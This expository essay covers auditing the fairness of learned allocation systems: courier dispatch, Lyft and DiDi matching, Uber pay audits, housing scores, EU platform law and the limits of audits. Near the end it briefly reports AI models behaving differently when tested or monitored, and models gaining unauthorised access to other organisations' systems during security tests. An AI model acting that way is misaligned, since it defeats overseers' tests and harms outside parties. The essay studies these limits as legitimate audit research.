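| Week 88 (failed) | Ana £13.10, Ben £12.20, Chloe £4.60; index 0.872 |
| Average hourly pay | Ana £12.10, Ben £11.60, Chloe £8.90 |
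| Not covered | Retrained versions, December, weeks with missed shifts |

Anyone can check the result by multiplying $(0.99/0.95)^{151}$ by $0.2^2$. The record should also come with all 153 payoff vectors, so that readers can recompute each week's index. Ekpo and colleagues' published summaries couldn't be reconciled without that kind of detail.

The choice of bet affects which policies can pass. This bet suits a policy that meets the condition in about 99% of weeks. For a policy that meets it in only 97% of weeks, the first stake tends to shrink, and the audit would probably end without a verdict even though the claim is true.

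On average, Chloe earns 26% less per hour than Ana under a policy that passed. She was also the lowest paid in both failed weeks. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because the Jain index doesn't depend on which courier earns the least. If the firm wants to rule out a gap this large, it could add a claim that each courier's average hourly pay is at least 90% of the highest. The auditor would have to test that claim on new weeks, because it is based on the results from these 153.

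## Auditing allocation systems in use

The auditor in that invented record had a simulator containing the couriers' policy, but outsiders who study real allocation systems usually have only records of results, which they get from drivers, public agencies or the operator. None of the outside studies below examined a team of learning agents, and in some cases the researchers couldn't tell whether any part of the system was learned.

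| System | Learned? | Learning agents | Source of this knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash dispatch | Yes | One per store, all sharing one network | Company's paper |
| Lyft matching | Yes | One set of learned values feeding a central matcher | Company's paper |
| DiDi dispatch | Yes | One table of learned values feeding a central matcher | Company's paper |
| Uber pay and job allocation, Britain | Not established | Not established | Drivers' records, which show only results |
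| Uber fares, Colorado | Not established | Not established | Drivers' records, which show only results |
| Housing priority, Los Angeles | No | None | Published questionnaire |
| Housing priority, Allegheny County | Yes | None (three predictive models) | Public documentation |

### How Lyft and DiDi match drivers

In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), the ride-hailing company Lyft describes the matching system it launched in all its markets in 2021. The paper models each driver as an agent, but all drivers share one value function, and a central program matches drivers with riders every few seconds. The value $V(s)$ of a place and time is the average amount that drivers there will go on to earn. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 a.m. and one makes 300 dollars and the other 150, the value is 225 dollars.

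The matcher scores each possible trip for each driver by

$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\big(\gamma^{d} V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

where $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ the chance of a cancellation, $d$ the length of the trip, and $s$ and $s'$ the driver's situation before and after it. Suppose a 20-dollar trip ends where the value is 150. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, it scores 20 + 150 − 100 = 70 for a driver in a suburb with a value of 100, and 20 + 150 − 180 = −10 for a driver downtown with a value of 180. The suburban driver gets the trip if both are free. This can help someone stuck in a quiet area, but only because it raises total earnings. The inputs that the paper lists don't include a driver's earnings so far, so a driver who has had a bad day gets no priority over one in the same spot who has had a good day.

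Lyft decided against using a deep neural network for the values it assigns to drivers because it wasn't transparent enough for such a critical component. The system instead adds up weighted factors such as area, time and vehicle type. An auditor with access could therefore look up the value assigned to a driver in Oakland at 7 a.m., if Lyft had stored the values, which change constantly.

To test the system, Lyft switched it on and off in each region for a month. Requests that Lyft couldn't match with a driver fell by 13%, and Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than 30 million dollars a year. These totals don't show how individual drivers fared, and the on-off design makes that hard to measure. Every driver's week included hours under both algorithms, so nobody could observe a full week's pay under either one. Lyft could still have compared each driver's hourly pay with the system on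 and off, which would show whether the same drivers kept losing out.

The Chinese company DiDi uses a similar design. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists "multi-agent" among its keywords, but the system has one central matcher, which uses a single table of location values. In live tests, total driver income rose by over 1.3%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that figure is an average over five cities, weighted by the number of calls, and the smallest markets saw no gain or a slight loss.

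DiDi also multiplies each match's score by the estimated probability that the trip will go ahead, which depends on how likely the driver is to accept it. If that estimate uses the driver's record of refusals, drivers who turn down bad jobs will also be offered fewer good ones.

### British Uber drivers' own records

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) audited Uber's pay and work allocation using data that drivers had requested from the company. At a workshop the researchers ran, one Uber driver in Britain described getting no offers and wondering whether the cause was two jobs they had just rejected.

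British and EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, requested this data for 258 drivers and obtained records of 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, with no number linking a payment to its trip, so the researchers matched them by time. They then compared the year before and the year after February 2023, when Uber began introducing "dynamic pricing". Under it, the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately, so Uber's share differs from trip to trip.

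| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Hourly pay of 114 drivers active in both years, including waiting time | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The first two rows are adjusted for inflation, and the third apparently isn't. All pay figures are before costs such as fuel. The last two rows show how an average can hide a change. Uber's average share was stable, as it claimed, but drivers were also right that it often took more, because it took over half the fare on some trips and lost money on others. Its share was also larger on expensive trips.

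Of the 114 drivers, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues conclude that inequality between drivers increased, and they plot the two groups' pay, which was similar beforehand and then diverged. The plot is weak evidence because the researchers sorted drivers by whether their pay fell or rose, so the groups would have diverged even if pay had only fluctuated at random. A better test would compare the Jain index of all 114 drivers' hourly pay in the two years, then do the same for two earlier years. The code and data are public, so others could run this test.

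The evidence that pay became less predictable is also mixed. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on trips from one year and used them to predict pay in another. A model trained on 2019 trips explained 83% of the variation in 2024 pay, almost as much as the 89% for a model trained on 2024 trips, although they write that models trained on data from before 2022 did consistently badly on 2023 and 2024. The model trained on 2022 trips did worse than guessing the average. Uber's files changed in February 2022, when the field for the passenger's fare seemed to change meaning for a year, and this might have made the models less accurate.

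The fall in pay is better supported, though its cause is uncertain. The 258 drivers, out of about 100,000 in Britain, volunteered through a campaigning organisation. Demand and the number of drivers also changed during the period, so Binns and colleagues don't attribute the fall to dynamic pricing alone. Their data contain the results of Uber's decisions but not the rule that produced them. The study is therefore an audit of pay and pricing, and its findings can't be used as evidence about a multi-agent policy.

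### When refused offers are missing

In Colorado, a drivers' union wanted to know whether Uber's offers were fair. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with the union to build *FairFare*, a tool for pooling drivers' data. They found that collecting offers was impractical because drivers would have had to screenshot each one within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. They instead measured Uber's share of the fare, which the tool could calculate from the payment records of completed trips.

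Calacci and colleagues found that Uber's average share was 30% across 76,625 trips by 45 drivers. The drivers had guessed 55%, so the audit corrected their beliefs as well as checking the company. The 30% isn't comparable with the 25% that Binns and colleagues found in Britain, because Binns and colleagues kept trips on which Uber lost money. Calacci and colleagues removed those trips, which can only raise the average.

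Uber's share concerns the split between the company and its drivers. The union's original question was about offers, and completed trips can't answer it. Suppose the records show that Fay completed ten trips at 12 dollars each and Gus completed ten at 20 dollars. Here are two histories that would produce those records:

- Uber offered both drivers the same twenty trips' worth of choices, ten at each price. Fay took the short trips, perhaps to stay near home, and Gus took the long ones.
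- Uber offered Fay only the 12-dollar trips and Gus only the 20-dollar ones, and both accepted everything.

If one group of drivers completes fewer trips than another, the system may have offered both groups the same number of trips and the first group refused more of them, or it may have offered the first group fewer trips. Equal offers would be fair by many criteria, but unequal offers might be discrimination. The records of completed trips are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. A log of every offer, including the refused ones, would distinguish the two cases.

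Acceptance rates alone don't show why some drivers' pay held up. In the British records, these drivers tended to accept a larger share of their offers. Uber might reward drivers for accepting, or these drivers might have received more offers worth accepting.

Calacci and colleagues' work also contributed to a Colorado law. Since February 2025, ride-hailing companies there have had to show drivers and passengers what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The law does not limit the company's share.

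### Priority scores for housing

A study of housing in Los Angeles also did not include refused offers. Case managers there scored homeless people from 0 to 17 by adding up points for their answers to a standard set of questions. People with higher scores generally had priority for permanent housing. The system involved no learning. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) analysed 139,931 assessments and found that 32% of white adults scored in the top-priority group, compared with 28% of Latino adults and 26% of Black adults. The gaps remained after the analysis accounted for age, sex, veteran status, area and year.

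The Markup couldn't establish whether white people were also more likely to get housing. The data showed each person's current status but not their history, and didn't record who had turned down an offer. The city's homelessness agency said researchers working with it had found no such effect on placements. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that the agency has since used the score to decide who is eligible rather than to rank people.

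Even when a scoring rule is simple enough to add up by hand, the people it scores may not get an explanation. The Los Angeles Times (2023) describes a woman who kept asking her case manager why she had scored too low for housing, but he didn't know.

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the same kind of questionnaire with a learned tool in 2020. Three models use county records to predict whether a person will go to jail, enter hospital for a mental health or similar crisis, or make at least four emergency-room visits in the next year. The tool combines the predictions into a score from 1 to 10. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the change. One author works at the university whose research centre built the tool, so the audit wasn't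 fully independent.

| Share enrolled with a housing provider | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White clients | 17.6% | 23.3% |
| Black clients | 14.5% | 19.5% |

The gap between white and Black clients' rates grew from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points, while Black clients' rate rose from 82% to 84% of white clients' rate. Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the tool had reduced the disparity, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a reduction. The extra change in the odds of enrolment for high-risk Black clients, relative to low-risk clients, could be anything from a 40% fall to a ninefold rise.

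Black and white clients enrolled at similar rates when their priority came from the learned score. The remaining gap arose where staff also used a short questionnaire, which they do when the county has little data on someone. The higher of the two scores counts, so the questionnaire can raise a person's priority but never lower it. Staff gave it to 24.5% of white clients and 11.8% of Black clients. Among those who took it, 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients enrolled. Differences in eligibility, such as long-term homelessness, explain some of this, and the rest could be chance because there were only 399 such assessments.

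Before the launch, the county commissioned an evaluation that found the models worked consistently across racial groups. That evaluation could be correct and still miss a disparity caused by the rule for combining scores. An auditor of a learned dispatcher could likewise miss a disparity if the agents pass a fairness test but the tie-break or the central optimiser favours some people over others.

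### Getting data and explanations from a company

The British audit was possible because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that Britain has largely kept. Enforcing rights under the GDPR can take years. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber in a case about drivers the company had dismissed automatically. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court found trade secrets don't justify withholding information needed to explain algorithmic decisions. Six months later, the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying.

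In September 2026, drivers began a collective claim over Uber's automated pay-setting and work allocation, a larger case that might settle some of the questions the British audit left open. It concerns about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that the claimants allege Uber trained its algorithm on drivers' past data, and that Uber rejects this allegation. If the court examines it, the case may establish whether the system is learned.

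### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) gives workers more than a right to their own data. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), its main rights over automated management are information about the systems, human review of significant decisions, and a way to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

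Article 9 of the directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their automated decisions and how much each one matters. For a system like DoorDash's, a company might list the three inputs to each store's agent (the number of outstanding orders, couriers' typical waiting time and the local shortage of couriers). That list would be accurate, but it wouldn't show couriers whether the work was divided fairly. Workers can also ask for an explanation of a decision and for a person to review it, but reviewing a single assignment won't reveal that one courier gets fewer good jobs than another every month.

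Of the Platform Work Directive's provisions, Article 10 comes closest to requiring fairness. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it. But the article doesn't specify how to measure equal treatment, over what period, or how large a gap is acceptable. Platforms must also report to the authorities, but the items described in Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including mandatory data sharing requirements* are the number of workers and their contract terms, which aren't enough to calculate a Jain index.

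Most workers can't yet use these rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until they do. On 1 December, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws. Two days later, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) put the number at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) tags alongside the other three.

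### When the AI Act applies to task allocation

Annex III of the EU's AI Act contains a separate list of high-risk uses, including AI systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers. A dispatcher that considers only where couriers are and which jobs are open may therefore fall outside the list, while one that uses Chloe's past refusals or customer ratings would be covered. A fairness correction based on each courier's past earnings might also cause a system to be covered, since earnings partly reflect behaviour. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, which would cover many European counterparts of the Allegheny tool.

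Companies that build high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The logs could help auditors a great deal if they included refused offers, but the EU AI Act doesn't specifically require that. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

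| Rule | What it requires | Fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Access to one's own data; safeguards for fully automated decisions | No measure of how to divide work or pay |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Disclosure of the fare and the driver's pay | None |
| Platform Work Directive | Information, explanation, human review, regular evaluation | Equal treatment, with no measure or threshold |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, bias checks, logs, human oversight | No measure of how to divide work or pay |

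Minimum-wage law sets a numerical criterion, a floor on each worker's hourly pay. The Platform Work Directive's provisions for establishing employee status could therefore affect the division of pay more directly than its rules on algorithms. Whether pay meets the floor still depends on which hours count as working time. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers' working time includes time spent logged in and available for trips, but Uber continued to pay only for trips and the drive to each pickup. Between 2020 and 2024, drivers in the British audit averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition and £15.98 when waiting time was included.

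## What an audit cannot establish

Missing data caused many of the gaps in those audits, and better records could fill them. But some limits would remain even if the auditor had complete records, an accurate simulator and the firm's full cooperation.

### Rare events and harms to a few people

Suppose a policy for assigning jobs to couriers leaves one courier without any jobs in one shift in 1,000. An auditor who simulates $n$ independent shifts has a $0.999^n$ chance of never seeing this happen. That chance is 74% for 300 shifts and falls below 5% only at 2,995. If the firm uses the policy in 50 towns, with one shift per town each evening, a courier will be left without jobs somewhere about once every 20 evenings on average.

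A frequent harm can also go unnoticed if it always falls on the same few people. Suppose a firm has 2,000 couriers, and its policy never offers work to five of them. The other 1,995 share those jobs and all earn the same. Total and average pay are unchanged, and the Jain index is 0.9975. Even if all five are among the firm's 1,000 women, women's average pay is only 0.5% below men's. The lowest pay is zero, which reveals the problem, but an auditor can be sure of finding it only by checking every courier. A random sample of 100 couriers has a 77% chance of missing all five.

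Auditors can find rare failures faster by searching for them than by testing at random. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

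The search relies on the agent having fallen much more often earlier in training, when it was weaker. A network learns from the training records which starting positions tend to lead to falls. The search then draws many starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent falls. This took 33 episodes for the median agent.

The failure rate among episodes chosen this way is far higher than in ordinary use, but the auditor can correct for this by weighting each failure. If the search picks icy evenings ten times as often as they occur, each failure on an icy evening counts as a tenth of a failure. Using such weights, Uesato and colleagues estimated the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 episodes, whereas random testing needed about 510,000.

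For the couriers, a failure could be any full shift in which someone gets no work. The auditor would need the training records, and the method assumes that early versions of the agents fail in ways similar to the final version. That assumption is doubtful for unequal roles. If Chloe's agent settled in the suburbs only near the end of training, the earlier records might contain nothing similar.

### Policies that differ where nobody looks

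An auditor also needs some clue about where to search, and there may not be one. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, study systems in which many policies earn almost the same reward but behave differently in a few places.

They describe each policy by its *occupancy*, the share of discounted time that it spends taking each action in each state. The distance between two occupancies is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. *Occupancy Rashomon capacity* measures how many clearly different occupancies there are among the policies that earn nearly the best return:

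$$\log_2 \mathcal{N}(\mathcal{D}_\varepsilon,\, 1-\gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_\varepsilon$ is the set of occupancies of all permitted policies whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\mathcal{N}$ is the smallest number of groups needed to cover this set when every member must lie within $1-\gamma$ of its group's centre. A capacity of 10 means 1,024 groups, and each additional unit doubles the number.

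In their *hidden-branch* construction, a process starts at a root and moves at random into one of $M$ corridors. Every state offers two actions, 0 and 1, which lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so every policy is optimal. Policy $i$ takes action 1 throughout corridor $i$ and action 0 in the others.

In a courier version, a town has 1,000 kitchens. Two couriers, Ana and Chloe, are sometimes equally close to a job, and the team earns the same whoever takes it. Each of 1,000 candidate policies gives such jobs to whoever has waited longer, except at one kitchen, different for each policy, where Ana always gets them. Training on the team's total earnings can't distinguish these policies, and the auditor wants to know which one the firm is using.

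In an *exact query*, the auditor describes a situation to the policy and gets back its full rule for choosing an action there. For example, the auditor can describe a tie at one kitchen, with Chloe having waited longer, and see who gets the job. If Ana gets it, the auditor has found the kitchen and therefore the policy, but if Chloe does, the auditor has ruled out one candidate.

Suppose every candidate is equally likely and the auditor asks about $n$ different kitchens. The chance that one of them is the special kitchen is $n/M$. Otherwise, the $M-n$ remaining candidates would all have given the same answers, so the auditor can only guess, with a chance of $1/(M-n)$ of being right. The overall chance of success is

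$$\frac{n}{M} + \frac{M-n}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{M-n} = \frac{n+1}{M}$$

Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer before the discovery is "Chloe". With 1,000 kitchens, a 90% chance of success requires $n+1 \geq 900$, so the auditor needs at least 899 queries. An auditor who can only watch shifts, each with one tie at a random kitchen, would need to watch about 2,300.

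A computer can make 899 queries in seconds. The "exponentially" in the title is relative to capacity, which is only about 10 here. The number of queries becomes a serious problem when a combination of conditions triggers the unusual behaviour. If the policy favours Ana only for one combination of 30 yes-or-no facts about the job, the weather and the couriers, there are over a billion combinations to check.

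An auditor learns less from each query if the policy is random and the query returns a single choice. Suppose ties go to Ana half the time at ordinary kitchens and 60% of the time at the special one, if there is one. Shihab and colleagues prove that even finding out whether a special kitchen exists takes on the order of $M/s^2$ queries, where $M$ is the number of kitchens and $s$ is the difference in probability, here 0.1. For 1,000 kitchens, that is on the order of 100,000 queries, or 400,000 if the special kitchen favours Ana only 55% of the time.

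### How far the bound reaches

The bound applies only when each query can expose few of the candidates. If a query can expose up to $b$ candidates, the chance of success is at most $(nb+1)/M$, so the bound soon becomes useless as $b$ grows.

Shihab and colleagues give an example where auditing is easy. An agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid between opposite corners by one of 3,432 equally short routes. The auditor asks what the agent does in the first square, then in the square it moves to, and so on. This identifies the route in 14 queries because each answer can rule out a large share of the routes. The table adds an invented policy that gives ties to Chloe only within a certain distance of her home, with 1,000 possible distances. Each query about the middle of the remaining distances rules out half of them.

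| Permitted policies | Number | Base-2 logarithm | Exact queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One special kitchen | 1,000 | 10.0 | 899 for a 90% chance |
| Shortest routes across a grid | 3,432 | 11.7 | 14 |
| One distance limit | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10 |

The number of possible policies is therefore a poor guide to how hard an audit will be.

An auditor may also not need to identify the policy. Yan and Zhang (2022) note in *Active Fairness Auditing* that an auditor needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random queries to estimate the gap between two groups' acceptance rates to within $\varepsilon$, however many policies are possible. In the town with 1,000 equally busy kitchens, favouring Ana at one of them reassigns less than 0.1% of tied jobs, and an auditor testing the average gap would be right to ignore it. But if Chloe lives beside that kitchen and gets most of her work there, she could lose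 much of her income. Only a claim about each courier's own pay would cover that loss.

### Keeping the policy fixed after the audit

Random queries don't protect against a firm that changes its policy after the audit. In an example based on Yan and Zhang's, a policy accepts all 800 applicants in one group, and the auditor queries 400 of them. The firm could then start rejecting the other 400. The group's acceptance rate would fall from 100% to 50%, yet repeating the auditor's queries would produce the same answers.

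One remedy is to restrict the firm to a narrower class of policies. If the firm may only choose a distance limit, ten queries identify the limit, and any later change would contradict an answer the auditor already has. Lyft's sum of weighted factors is closer to such a class than a deep neural network is.

The remedy doesn't work if the class of permitted models is too flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the permitted models can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing queries protects against later changes better than random sampling. In the paper's experiments on yes-or-no classifiers, the more flexible types of model were also harder to audit robustly. The paper argues that regulators need more than black-box access. For instance, an auditor with a deposited copy of the policy could check whether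 the firm is still using the same file.

If the firm needs a flexible policy, it can instead train new versions to stay close to one that an auditor has already examined. Shihab and colleagues propose maximising

$$V(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the policy's return, $\pi_0$ is the audited reference, $D$ is the distance between the two policies' occupancies and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. The reference must already earn the best possible return. A new policy can't earn more, so if its score is within $\alpha$ of the reference's, its penalty is at most $\alpha$ and its distance at most $\alpha/\lambda$.

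In a six-by-six grid with 252 shortest routes and $\alpha = 0.01$, a penalty weight of 0.02 leaves 16 routes, and a weight of 0.1 leaves only the reference. But the distance from the reference is an average over everything the policy does. If ties at one kitchen make up a thousandth of all decisions, a policy can reverse every one of them and remain within about 0.001 of the reference. A limit of 0.01 would permit that, so the limit has to be smaller than the frequency of the rarest behaviour that matters. The method also passes on any unfairness in the reference, and Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is hard to estimate reliably in large systems.

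### When the surroundings change

A policy can become unfair without any change to its code. In the invented audit record, Ana, Ben and Chloe averaged £12.10, £11.60 and £8.90 an hour, which gives a Jain index of 0.98. If a fourth courier joins and takes half of Chloe's suburban work, her pay falls to £4.45 an hour and the index for the original three falls to 0.88, although all three agents behave as they did in the audit.

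Changes in demand can have a similar effect. The audit excluded December. If the policy failed in all four December weeks, it would pass in at most 92% of the year's weeks.

Which changes matter depends on the fairness criterion. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when the rate of an outcome, such as repaying a loan, changes within a group but the classifier stays the same, some criteria are unaffected and others can drift. Suppose a lender accepts 80% of people who would repay and 20% of people who wouldn't, in both of two groups. If half of each group would repay, the lender accepts 50% of each. If the share who would repay falls to 30% in one group, its acceptance rate falls to 38%. The groups' acceptance rates now differ by 12 percentage points, which violates group parity, but equal opportunity still holds because the lender still accepts 80%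 of those who would repay in each group.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured how fairness changed over a decade in models that made medical predictions rather than allocations. They trained the models on operations performed at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict patients' risk of death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models every quarter until 2023, on about 1.57 million further operations. They left one version of each model unchanged and updated the other whenever an automatic alarm showed that the predicted risks for all patients together had drifted too far from the actual rates.

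The models were more accurate for women from the start. The table shows what happened to the difference in accuracy between women and men.

| Prediction | Gap without updates | Number of updates | Gap with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Widened | 6 | Returned to near its original size |
| Death | Widened | 2 | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Widened | 4 | No clear difference from the model without updates |

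An update can also widen the gap between groups while improving predictions for all of them. Without updates, the pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap in reliability. The updates improved the predictions for both, but more for men, and in later years the gap was larger than it was without updates. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the model that was getting worse for men, which is another case of levelling down.

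These updates only adjusted the predicted risks. Retraining a team of agents is a bigger change because it can reassign the couriers' roles. A firm that retrains every night would therefore have to repeat the audit every night or have an auditor test the training method itself.

A change in the population doesn't always make a policy less fair. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), learned hiring policies were not substantially less fair when 70% of applicants were men than when half were. Developers can also prepare for some changes. The method in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trains a classifier to be fair across a range of group proportions, but it doesn't cover other kinds of change.

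The firm and the auditor can agree in advance which changes will trigger a new audit. For the couriers, these might be a new version of any agent, a change of more than 10% in the number of couriers, or demand outside the range in the simulated weeks. A fall in any one courier's pay relative to the others should also be a trigger, because a measure of the whole group can miss it. Davis and colleagues' alarm tracked all patients together, and women were only 9% of the cases, so it could easily miss a problem that affected mainly women. Slow changes may not set off any trigger, so the auditor should also repeat the audit at fixed intervals.

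### When the test differs from real use

The 95% confidence in the couriers' certificate accounts only for chance in which simulated weeks the auditor drew, not for errors in the simulator. If simulated customers always answer the door and real ones in Chloe's area often don't, the simulator will overstate her pay in every week, and simulating more weeks won't correct the error.

Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six AI models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference to their success rates. Telling them the test's correct purpose shifted the rates substantially in one direction, and telling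 them a wrong purpose shifted the rates in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

Models can often recognise a test, and the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that they sometimes behave differently when monitored. A courier's agent can do the same without understanding what a test is. If every simulated shift starts with exactly 20 open jobs and real shifts rarely do, the agent's network can respond to that difference. A firm could also write a special rule for shifts that start with 20 jobs, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests.

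Auditors can look for all these problems by replaying last month's orders, starting positions and logged hours in the simulator, then comparing each courier's simulated pay with their actual pay in the firm's logs. If Chloe earns £8.90 an hour in the simulator but £7 in the logs, the certificate doesn't describe her real situation. The comparison won't show whether the simulator, the policy or the couriers' own choices caused the gap, but the auditor needs to investigate it before relying on the result.

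This depends on the firm keeping its logs permanently, because nobody knows in advance which records a later investigation will need. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the AI company Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of relevant transcripts, and that the company found a fourth incident when it examined them in August. It then searched about 481 million stored transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic could not have corrected the mistake if it had kept only the first scan's results.

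For the couriers, the log should include every open job, each agent's observation and choice, any random draw used to break a tie, and the version of each policy in use. An auditor who learns next year that ties at one kitchen always went to Ana could work out how much Chloe lost. But the log can't show what the policy would do in situations that haven't happened yet.
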